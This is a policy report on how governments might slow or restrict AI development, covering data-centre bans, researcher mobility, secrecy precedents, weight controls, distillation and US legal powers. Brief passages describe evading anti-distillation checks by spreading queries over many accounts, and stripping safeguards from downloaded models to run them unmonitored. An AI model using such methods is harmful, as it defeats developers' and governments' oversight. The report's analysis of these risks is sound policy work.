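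Singapore's pause on new data centres offers the best evidence that restrictions in one place move construction to another. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, had about 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021. By 2024 the total was well over 1,000 megawatts, including those under construction or planned, which is many times what Singapore approved after its pause. The pause cannot account for all of this, because Johor also had cheaper land and power, and Chinese companies wanted to rent abroad the chips they could not import. But companies that needed to be close to Singapore could get most of what they wanted in Johor, an hour away.

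A project blocked by one local government may be able to continue on the same site under another. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a proposed large data centre, which would have used the city's water. The developer kept the site, which remained under county jurisdiction, and switched to a design that needed much less water. The evidence from Ireland is harder to interpret, because growth continued at sites that already had connections and nobody knows how many of the refused projects went to other countries.

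AI training is easier to move than most data-centre work. Banks and video services want servers near their customers, but a training run can take place wherever there is enough power. The effect of a local ban on the world's compute therefore depends on whether chips or powered buildings are in shorter supply. If chips are scarcer, the ones that New York turns away will go to Texas or Malaysia. If powered buildings are scarcer, a ban leaves chips in storage until another site is ready. There are signs of both shortages. Chipmakers cannot meet demand, and Microsoft's chief executive said in late 2025 that the company might have chips it could not plug in. Either way, scattered local bans will mostly delay projects and raise their cost, unless so many places adopt them that developers run out of good sites.

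Sanders's bill addresses the displacement of data centres to other countries by forbidding exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws on AI, jobs and data centres. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so American chip companies would lose most of their market for new AI chips at home and abroad. Chinese chips would remain available, though China makes far fewer of them. The export controls would therefore bring the bill close to a worldwide restriction, which a domestic construction ban could not achieve alone.

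### Power plants on site

Developers can also get round a grid limit by generating their own electricity. When xAI opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024, the local grid could supply only a small part of the power it needed, so the company ran dozens of gas turbines on trailers before the county granted an air permit for 15 in July 2025. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, has since sued over xAI's South Memphis data centre. In September 2026 the Trump administration pressed the judge to let it join the case, calling the site critical to military efforts, according to *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP* (Moltzen, 2026). A local agency that tries to enforce its rules on a leading AI site may therefore face opposition from the national government.

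On-site generation also has limits. Three companies (GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries) make most of the world's large gas turbines, and buyers already faced waits of several years in 2025. Smaller turbines, engines and fuel cells are easier to get but often cost more per unit of power. A gas plant also needs a pipeline and usually an air permit. New York's order may therefore be harder to evade, because it suspends environmental permits rather than grid connections. A developer there that planned its own gas plant instead of using the grid would normally need a permit from the same agency.

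## Restricting researchers and the knowledge they carry

A developer with plenty of chips and electricity still needs people who know how to train a model. Governments can restrict where these people work and whom they help, and can try to keep their knowledge secret. They have tried both with earlier technologies, and succeeded more with nuclear weapons than with encryption.

### How many people matter

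In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a worldwide halt to the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They would restrict research as well as training, so they tried to count the researchers. They added up the contributors credited for six leading models, from 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5 to 168 for Moonshot's Kimi K2, and got 2,708. Anthropic, xAI and some other companies don't publish enough detail to be included, so Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 researchers in all. Including people elsewhere who could contribute, they estimate thousands or tens of thousands.

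Far fewer people may be able to lead such work. David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to develop a leading model.

The cost of monitoring depends on which group a government chooses. The last column below shows how many full-time interviewers the government would need to interview everyone in the group twice a year, if each could do 200 interviews.

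| Group | People | Interviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| People Luan would trust to develop a leading model | Under 150 | 2 |
| Researchers at top AI companies | About 5,000 | 50 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | 700 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | 10,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Perhaps 10 million | 100,000 |

A large state could afford to interview everyone in the first three groups. But membership of these groups changes. If a government kept Luan's 150 people from working, companies would promote others, who would probably make more expensive mistakes but would also learn from them.

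### What documents leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire by working with others and cannot fully write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. No laboratory succeeded from written sources alone, and those that did succeed had been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

Training a large model also takes such skill. An engineer who has watched many training runs may recognise early that one is going wrong, or know which small experiments will give misleading results. When the engineer changes jobs, the new employer gains knowledge it could not have downloaded.

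This gives governments a reason to restrict people even when papers circulate freely, and it also means that such restrictions slow learning on both sides. Li, a researcher at RSIS in Singapore, expects elite researchers to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers move less. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li told CNA in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026).

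### American limits on people

The best-known recent American restriction, which has little to do with AI, is President Trump's September 2025 order that employers pay $100,000 for certain new H-1B visas, which let them hire skilled foreigners temporarily. Twenty states sued, and a federal judge voided the fee in June 2026 (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). An appeals court refused to suspend that ruling in July (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026), but Trump extended the order for another year in September (Jacob, *Trump extends USD 100,000 H-1B visa payment requirement for another year*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security has also proposed a fee of $103,265 through the ordinary rule-making process, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026).

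The order was meant to protect American workers, so it does not single out AI researchers. If the fee returns, it will hardly deter a company that pays its best researchers millions of dollars, but it could stop a university or small start-up from hiring foreign researchers. That would push them towards the largest AI companies, the opposite of what someone trying to slow those companies would want.

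A more selective order in May 2020 barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support China's policy of using civilian technology for its army. CSET estimated that the order could affect 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who began American graduate programmes in science and engineering each year.

American law also restricts what foreigners may learn once they have arrived. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States counts as a "deemed export", for which the employer may need a licence. A Chinese engineer in California could need government permission to see a design that an American colleague works on every day. The rule does not apply to published information or to basic research that a university intends to publish, so it hardly affects academic work on AI. American chip companies employ many foreign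 engineers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security exempted deemed exports from the licence requirements in its 2023 chip rule.

The 2022 rule against helping advanced Chinese fabs without a licence applies to Americans even when no American product is involved. Shortly after the rule appeared, the Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Many had to consider giving up their job or their nationality. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC after a career in Silicon Valley, was listed as American in its earlier annual reports and as Chinese in the one for 2024. The rule is most effective against people who want to remain American, because it can't stop someone who is willing to change nationality to stay at a company they built in China.

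### China's exit bans

Since early 2026, China has limited foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). By September, officials had told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed permission, even for short trips. Officials became more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion. Beijing later made Meta undo the purchase.

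China first imposed these travel limits without a public rule but has since published one, which took effect on 15 September 2026. The rule lets officials stop citizens from leaving if they break export-control or technology-trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Citizens who return after harming national security abroad can face an exit ban of six months to three years, according to Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). The state-run Global Times calls the changes a refinement of existing rules. A Taiwanese official says they give legal cover to what border officers were already doing and leave the officers more discretion.

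China already used exit bans widely. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) cites the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders, which found about 136,000 court verdicts imposing exit bans last year, a tenfold increase in five years. That total covers all kinds of legal cases, so it gives little indication of how many AI researchers are affected.

These measures, like Britain's old ban on the emigration of skilled artisans, work best on people officials have already identified as valuable. Bloomberg expects that ambitious young specialists may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave. If many leave, China will lose them before it knows which of them are valuable. Those who stay will have fewer chances to learn from colleagues abroad.

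### Where researchers go

Carnegie China, a research centre, studied researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In 2022, 46.4% of the top researchers worked in the United States and 27.1% in China. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that in 2025 China had 40.6% and the United States 34.2%. Peking and Tsinghua universities now lead the ranking of employers, and ETH Zurich and Oxford have dropped out of the top group (Stan 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*).

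Conference papers are an imperfect measure because leading American companies publish much less of their research than they used to. Some of the American decline may reflect secrecy rather than a loss of people.

There is little sign that Chinese researchers are leaving the United States in large numbers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 41 of them in companies and 40 as professors. Ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities and three to other countries, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*. About 2% left each year, although most of the period came before the latest visa restrictions. Across all sciences, the number of researchers moving to China rose from 31 in 2004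 to 1,409 in 2022.

China also attracts few foreign researchers. The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that there are 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States for every person who made the opposite journey. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) treats this as a count of Chinese researchers returning home, but the context suggests that the ratio compares Chinese people working in America with foreigners working in China.

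China's growing share therefore comes mainly from people who never left. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports on a study by the Hoover Institution and Stanford, which found that China now produces researchers for its leading models who have never trained, worked or published abroad. Hoover had found in 2025 that this was already true of more than half of DeepSeek's researchers. The newer study concludes that visa limits and export controls alone can no longer close the American talent gap with China.

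Visa limits could even widen it. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that the first 11 researchers Meta named for its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were all immigrants, seven of them from China. A researcher who can't get an American visa will usually continue the same work elsewhere. World progress slows only if the researcher has fewer chips or less experienced colleagues there, and even then a rival may gain.

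### Qian Xuesen

The United States has made this mistake before, with Qian Xuesen. He came from China to study in 1935, became a leading rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He also advised the American military and questioned captured German rocket engineers in 1945. In 1950 the government accused him of having been a communist, which he denied, and withdrew his security clearance.

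Qian could no longer do much of his work, so he decided to return to China. Officials then stopped him from leaving. They detained him for two weeks and confined him to the Los Angeles area for five years, partly because they expected his knowledge to go out of date. In 1955 they let him go during negotiations over Americans held in China.

The following year Qian became head of China's first missile research institute. China tested a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched a satellite in 1970. Dan Kimball, a former Navy secretary who had tried to keep Qian in the country, called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

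Some of Qian's knowledge of particular rockets probably went out of date, but he still knew how to plan a large research programme and train engineers, which China needed more. The Soviet Union also supplied missiles and experts until 1960, so China would have built missiles without him, though perhaps later. A government that makes foreign researchers unwelcome may likewise have to choose between holding innocent people against their will and letting them take their experience to a rival.

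### Nuclear secrets

Governments can also try to restrict the knowledge itself. The most ambitious American attempt began with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about building nuclear weapons or producing their fuel secret from the moment someone thinks of it, unless officials decide to release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Ordinary classification covers information the government produces or controls, but this law also covers the ideas of a private physicist who has never seen a classified document.

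It is still unclear whether the American constitution allows this. In 1979 the magazine The Progressive planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had used public sources and interviews. The government asked a court to stop publication, and the judge agreed, fearing that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war. While the magazine appealed, other people worked out much of the same information, and a newspaper printed a letter that contained it. The government then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it.

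Morland had explained a principle, not how to build a working bomb, though the affair is often told as proof that secrecy fails. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that this difference matters. Weapons designers they interviewed described judgement that people learn over years from experienced colleagues and from tests. If countries stopped designing weapons and the last designers retired, their successors would have the documents but would have to reinvent part of the skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this loss of skill a kind of uninvention.

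Later events supported them. In the 2000s the United States needed more Fogbank, a classified warhead material it had last made in the 1980s. It had kept few records, and most of the staff who knew the process had left. Relearning it took years and cost tens of millions of dollars. There is also contrary evidence. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists without weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in about three years, though they never had to build it.

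A long halt to large training runs might erode AI skills in a similar way. But companies would still have their code, records and finished models, and programmers would keep using many of the same skills for permitted work. A nuclear weapon designer also needs plutonium or enriched uranium, so secrecy is only one of several obstacles. The comparable physical obstacle for AI is chips, and secrecy would be a much weaker defence without controls on them.

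### Encryption

Encryption had no such physical obstacle. Until 1996 the United States classified strong encryption software as a weapon, and companies needed a licence to export it. They could generally export versions with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by such a key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. The domestic version used 128-bit keys, which would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long to break.

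Foreign customers had reason to look for suppliers outside the United States, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Officials also allowed the export of a book containing encryption code but not of a floppy disk containing the same code. The makers of the encryption program PGP exploited this by printing its code as a book, which people abroad could scan.

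Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. Officials told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. His lawyers argued that computer code is speech, because programmers use it to express ideas, and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that forces people to get official permission before they speak. The trial court agreed, and so did two of three appeal judges in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case before a larger panel.

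In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed the rules. Companies could sell most encryption products abroad after a single technical review, and people could publish source code online if they notified the government. Bernstein's case therefore never produced a final ruling on whether the old system was constitutional. In a separate case in April 2000, another appeals court held that source code is protected speech but left open how far the government could restrict it.

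The controls did have some effect. Many products shipped with weak encryption throughout the 1990s, which presumably made them easier for American intelligence agencies to read. But the weak versions remained in use after the policy ended, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using export-grade encryption and then read supposedly secure traffic.

AI has something in common with both encryption and nuclear technology. Its methods spread as easily as encryption code, and the encryption case is a better guide to algorithms and to models small enough to run anywhere. The nuclear case is more relevant to large training runs, because anyone who learns the methods still has to obtain many chips to train a leading model.

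### Model weights and copied abilities

The weights of a finished model contain the results of both the research and the compute. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule created an export-control category for them, 4E091. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP whose developers had not published the weights. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the Bureau of Industry and Security removed the category on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

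Customs officers could not have enforced such a control. A model of one terabyte contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so over a connection of one gigabit per second it takes:

(8 × 10¹²) ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes

The control would not have stopped thieves either, since they would not have applied for a licence. It targeted lawful transfers, such as an American company placing its best model in a foreign data centre. It could have made those companies protect their weights better, and given prosecutors another charge against anyone who leaked them. The exemption for published weights was hard to avoid, because nobody can recall a file already on thousands of computers. But it also let developers escape the control by publishing their models' weights.

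Someone who cannot get the weights may still copy some of the model's abilities from its outputs. In a method called distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. How well this works depends on what the weaker model can already do. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers imitated its style well but gained little factual knowledge. DeepSeek got a better result in January 2025, when it trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its R1 reasoning model. One of these models scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, while a model that started from the same weights but learned by trial and error scored 47%.

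American and Chinese companies now both have reason to worry about this. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that each country has recently accused the other of stealing its models' capabilities. According to InternetUA, Gizmodo reported in September that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Anthropic's model Claude.

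A control on weights does not stop distillation, because the weights never leave the owner's computers. Companies can check who their customers are, look for suspicious patterns of questions and hide the model's reasoning. These measures make copying more expensive, but a determined copier can spread its questions over many accounts, and each check also burdens ordinary customers. Distillation is a serious problem for a government trying to hold back a rival. It matters less to a government trying to stop the most capable models from improving, because it mostly spreads abilities that already exist.

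### A ban on research that advances general AI

Limits on chips and training would gradually weaken if researchers kept finding better methods. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, work that takes 16 such chips today would take about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible. A single discovery could suddenly bring that point closer. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, or almost two years of ordinary progress.

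They therefore propose to ban or monitor four kinds of research:

- better training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training across scattered computers, or for evading the agreement's limits on compute
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. An international office would sort the restricted work into "prohibited" research, which nobody could do, and "controlled" research, which could continue under monitoring. It could move the boundary as the science changed. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

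The exemption for applications would be difficult to apply. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, tested it mainly on translation, so an official reviewing the project beforehand could reasonably have classified it as an application. Safety research is also hard to classify, because understanding why a model fails can help someone improve it. A narrow definition of restricted research would miss some important advances, but broadening it would stop a great deal of useful work.

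To check compliance, each country would set up an agency. It would stay in contact with researchers in related fields and penalise violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum and money. Inspectors at data centres would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of secret research.

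Parts of this have precedents. International nuclear inspectors interview plant operators, and from 1994 the International Science and Technology Center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Paying AI researchers to change fields might be cheaper than policing them, and would leave fewer people with a reason to hide their work. At a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, biologists agreed to restrict some of their own experiments, but most of them could continue their careers under those restrictions, which many AI researchers could not do if their work were restricted.

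Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project with many researchers and chips. They admit that a few people using ordinary computers to work on a different approach to AI would be much harder to find. A ban would still slow such a group by cutting it off from funding, conferences and most potential colleagues. The ban would be least reliable at preventing discoveries that need little compute, and those would also do the most to weaken the limits on chips.

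In the United States, the ban on publishing and teaching would probably meet the same objections as the encryption controls did. The government could argue that advanced AI is less like encryption than like the hydrogen bomb, whose danger led the judge in the Progressive case to accept a prior restraint. But it would have to show more than a general fear of where research might lead. Limits on running experiments regulate what people do with machines, so they would be easier to defend than limits on describing experiments. The government could also stop funding the research, but neither measure would prevent someone from explaining a new method in a paper.

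### When AI does the research

All these measures depend on research needing human researchers. AI systems now do some of that work, and visa restrictions don't affect them. Suppose they do 80% of a developer's research and could also do any of its human staff's work. If a government removed half the staff, the developer would lose only 10% of its research effort. It would lose more if people were still essential for some tasks, such as choosing which experiments to run, but this extra loss would shrink as AI got better at those tasks.

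AI also changes the argument from tacit knowledge. A model that has learned to run experiments and correct failed training runs has some of the skill that engineers used to take with them when they left. Its owner can copy it to another country in hours and run many copies at once. Banning engineers from leaving the country doesn't prevent this. Interviews with a laboratory's staff will also reveal less if the staff no longer know everything its AI systems are working on.

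Enforcing a research ban would then require controlling inference as well as training. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing research towards superintelligence. That judgement is out of date, since leading developers now use AI for a growing share of their research. Inspectors would have to tell whether a data centre's models were improving a hospital's software or designing their own successors, and both may look like ordinary programming. Companies already screen requests for help with biological weapons and could screen for AI research too. But someone who has downloaded a capable model can remove its safeguards and run it on a few chips, where no company sees the requests.

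## The legal powers a government needs

American export law lets officials act quickly and far beyond US borders, but it gives them almost no power over how much compute an American company may own or use at home. The US government already has most of the authority it needs to hold back a rival, but it would need different laws to slow everyone, because that means restricting American companies too.

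### What export law allows

Most American chip controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is part of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021). The Act covers exports, which take an item out of the United States or release technology to a foreigner inside it; reexports, which take an item from one foreign country to another; and in-country transfers, which change an item's user or use within a foreign country. The Commerce Department can list items that need a licence, list foreign companies it considers a threat, and tell a single exporter by letter that it needs a licence, as it did with Nvidia for the H20 chip. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, and civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction.

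The Act exempts these decisions from most of the usual procedures for federal rules, including advance public comment and the usual route for challenging an agency in court. A domestic compute agency would have these exemptions only if Congress granted them.

Congress limited the purposes for which the government can use export controls. These purposes include denying military advantages to other countries, carrying out international agreements and preserving American leadership in technology. An export ban meant to slow AI everywhere would be easier to defend if it carried out a treaty, but it would still conflict with the goal of preserving American leadership.

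The best-known list of foreign companies is the Entity List. Officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. Anyone sending a listed company items covered by American export rules needs a licence, and officials often review applications with a presumption of refusal. Listing does not freeze a company's money or stop Americans from buying its products. Huawei has been on the list since 2019.

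The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) allows more drastic measures. Once the President has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* lets him block or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreigner has an interest. He can confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners involved in them. With some exceptions, he also can't restrict trade in "information or informational materials". The 2018 Act has the same limit. It is an open question whether published model weights count as such information.

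### A chip from Taiwan for a buyer in Malaysia

A product made abroad can fall under American export rules if it contains enough American parts. The foreign direct product rule extends those rules to some products with no American parts, if their makers used American technology. The 2018 Act refers to items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" without spelling out this test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* define which foreign products meet it.

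Suppose a Japanese company designs a data-centre chip with a TPP of 10,000, TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a Malaysian data-centre company buys it. No American company takes part in the sale. The seller still has to work through four questions:

1. **Did its makers use American technology?** The chip qualifies if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, such as chip design programs. It also qualifies if any essential machine in the fab, including test equipment, is itself a product of such technology, wherever that machine was built. TSMC uses machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research, so the answer is yes.
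2. **Is it a controlled type of chip?** Yes, because its TPP is above 4,800.
3. **Does the rule cover the destination?** The version of November 2024 covered certain countries, not including Malaysia, and companies with Chinese headquarters anywhere. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it to the whole world. The rule of November 2026 kept that extension, as Morrison Foerster point out.
4. **Does this sale need a licence?** Yes, because Malaysia is one of the five countries added in November. If the buyer had an American parent company, the seller would only have to report the shipment. A sale to a German company would normally need no licence, unless the seller knew that the data centre would provide significant computing power to Chinese companies.

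If the Malaysian company later takes on Chinese customers and passes the limit, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats the change of use as a transfer. A law about moving goods can therefore cover a rental in which no chip moves. This interpretation is new. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, which appears to predate the rule, argued that the bureau lacked a clear legal framework for cloud access. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about the legal status of some earlier data centres "contestable".

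A separate version of the direct product rule covers a much wider range of goods when the buyer or user is Huawei or another specially marked company on the Entity List. TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020 because of this version.

American police can't enforce any of this in Taiwan or Malaysia. TSMC complies largely because it depends on American machines, software and customers. The rule will therefore weaken as other countries replace American suppliers, and a fab that used only Chinese technology would not be covered. The rule also has diplomatic limits. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended it to more chipmaking machines but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls.

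### Where export law stops

If TSMC made the same chip in Arizona and an American developer installed a million of them in Texas, nothing would be exported. There would be no in-country transfer either, because that term covers only transfers within a foreign country. Importing the chips from Taiwan instead would not count as a reexport, which has to end in another foreign country. Officials also could not put the developer on the Entity List, which is for foreigners.

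The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* covers some activities of Americans wherever they are, but only those connected to missiles, to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, or to foreign military, security or intelligence services. Neither these provisions nor the rule on deemed exports limits the size of a training run.

IEEPA comes closer, because it covers the use of property inside the United States if any foreigner has an interest in it. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using it to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. If a data centre had a foreign lender or tenant, the government might be able to restrict the entire site. But the President would have to show that the threat came largely from abroad, which would be hard if he was worried about an American company's own research.

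### Powers over compute at home

| Source of power | What it clearly permits | What is disputed | Must the government pay owners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Putting defence orders first, collecting information from industry, sharing out scarce goods for defence | Whether officials may hold chips back from everyone | It pays for what it buys, and the Act gives it no general power to seize chips |
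| New federal licensing law | Limits on owning or using large amounts of compute | How much Congress can leave to an agency, and how far the limits affect speech | Yes if owners must surrender chips, probably not for most limits on use |
| State power over land and utilities | Refusing building permits and regulating local utilities | Rules that target AI itself or affect other states | Rarely for a pause, more likely if land loses all its value |

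Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. President Biden used the Act's power to collect information for his 2023 reporting rule on large training runs. The Act's allocation power is more promising for restricting AI's inputs. It lets the President distribute materials, services and facilities as he thinks necessary for national defence. In April 2020 the government used this power to keep masks and other protective equipment in the country.

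However, the President can control the general civilian market for a material only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot meet defence needs in a less disruptive way. Reserving chips for the Pentagon could pass this test. Leaving chips idle because AI might become dangerous fits the test badly, because it makes a scarce material scarcer. A supporter of the restriction could reply that preventing an AI disaster is national defence, which the Act defines broadly. Even if a court agreed, the restriction could lapse, because Congress has to renew most of the Act every few years.

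A new statute would be much more secure. Congress can regulate commerce between the states, and courts have interpreted this power broadly enough to cover chips and cloud computing. The Atomic Energy Act already requires a licence to run a nuclear reactor, and a compute law could require one for clusters or training runs above a threshold. Courts stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws in 2024, so Congress would need to state explicitly that the agency can lower the threshold as training methods improve, and on what grounds.

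US states can refuse building permits without Congress's permission, but they have less freedom when a rule affects the rest of the country. Federal regulators control interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity. The Constitution also limits discrimination against other states' businesses, so New York could refuse every large data centre but could not refuse only those owned by Californian companies. A state that limited AI training directly might face a federal lawsuit, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws.

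### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use, so a government that made owners hand over their chips would almost certainly have to pay them. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government could not make raisin growers set aside part of their crop without compensation, even to stabilise the market. Compensation usually means market value, so if the chip buyback that Krueger proposes were compulsory, the government would not need to offer a premium, but it would still have to pay the chips' market value, which is the main cost.

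A government usually owes owners less compensation for limiting how they use their property than for taking it. Courts consider how much the owner loses, what the owner could reasonably expect when investing, and what kind of action the government took. During the Second World War, the US government ordered most of the country's gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more useful work. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court held that the government owed them nothing because it had not taken possession of the mines. A temporary halt to large training runs would resemble that order, especially if owners could still use their chips for inference. A permanent ban on most uses would be more likely to require compensation, since companies bought the chips when those uses were lawful.

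Governments can also pause construction with fairly little risk of having to pay compensation. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. These cases give governments a financial reason to leave chips with their owners and restrict how the chips are used, even though inspectors could more easily verify that the chips were gone.

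### How far a president can stretch an old statute

A president who thought AI was becoming dangerous might not want to wait for Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no statute authorised it. A president today might be tempted to claim that authority under a broadly worded emergency law, as President Trump did when he used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country.

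In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against those tariffs, holding that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. The President could still use IEEPA to ban chip sales to a foreign buyer, because the decision left his power to prohibit transactions intact. But he could not use it to impose a tariff on chips or to tax foreign customers' use of compute.

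Three of the six justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance. They saw no exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough without the doctrine. The doctrine threatens a domestic limit on compute more than this split suggests, because in 2022 six justices used it to restrict the Environmental Protection Agency's power over power plants. A national cap based on the Defense Production Act would also be a domestic measure, and it would be very expensive and unprecedented.

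An order can stay in force for a while even if its legal basis is doubtful. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, lower courts suspended their own rulings against the tariffs, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court decided. The administration then turned to other trade laws. By August a court had rejected the second legal basis as well, and 25 states were suing over the third, according to Xinhua's *25 U.S. states sue Trump administration over Section 301 tariffs* (2026). A president with a weak legal argument could delay some training runs in the same way, if judges let the order stand during the case. But companies would be reluctant to dismantle anything they expected to need again after winning.

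### Taking a share of chip revenue

The 2018 Act forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with an export licence application. When Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 chip sales in China, several former officials cited this ban in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). An official at the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that the licences did not mention the payment.

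The government collects its 25% on the H200 indirectly, by requiring the chips to enter the United States for testing and charging a tariff on them under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. This law lets the President "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court contrasted it with IEEPA because Section 232 expressly mentions duties. The tariff proclamation, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), identifies America's dependence on foreign chips as the threat, but it exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products and public bodies. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) concludes that the combined measures amount to an export fee.

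Dong (2026) argues in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that the charge is both a forbidden licence fee and a tax that Congress never authorised. It may also break the Constitution's ban on taxing exports. That ban applies to Congress too, so Congress may prohibit chip exports but not tax them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) sets out possible replies. Importers pay the tariff when chips arrive, not when they leave. It might apply to some chips that stay in the country and would not apply to chips made in America and sold to China. The Service found no court decision interpreting the fee ban and called the outcome uncertain. Dong's argument about what the charge does in practice is stronger, because the H200s would have no reason to pass through the United States without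 the testing rule.

The practical difficulty is finding a plaintiff. Nvidia has little reason to sue, since the government could refuse the licences if it could not collect the money. Dong, who works for a group that brings lawsuits over the safety of science and technology, suggests rival chipmakers, cloud companies that rent to Chinese customers, American buyers facing longer waits, and states that lose tax revenue. A victory would not necessarily tighten the controls, because the government might issue the licences without charge instead of ceasing to issue them.

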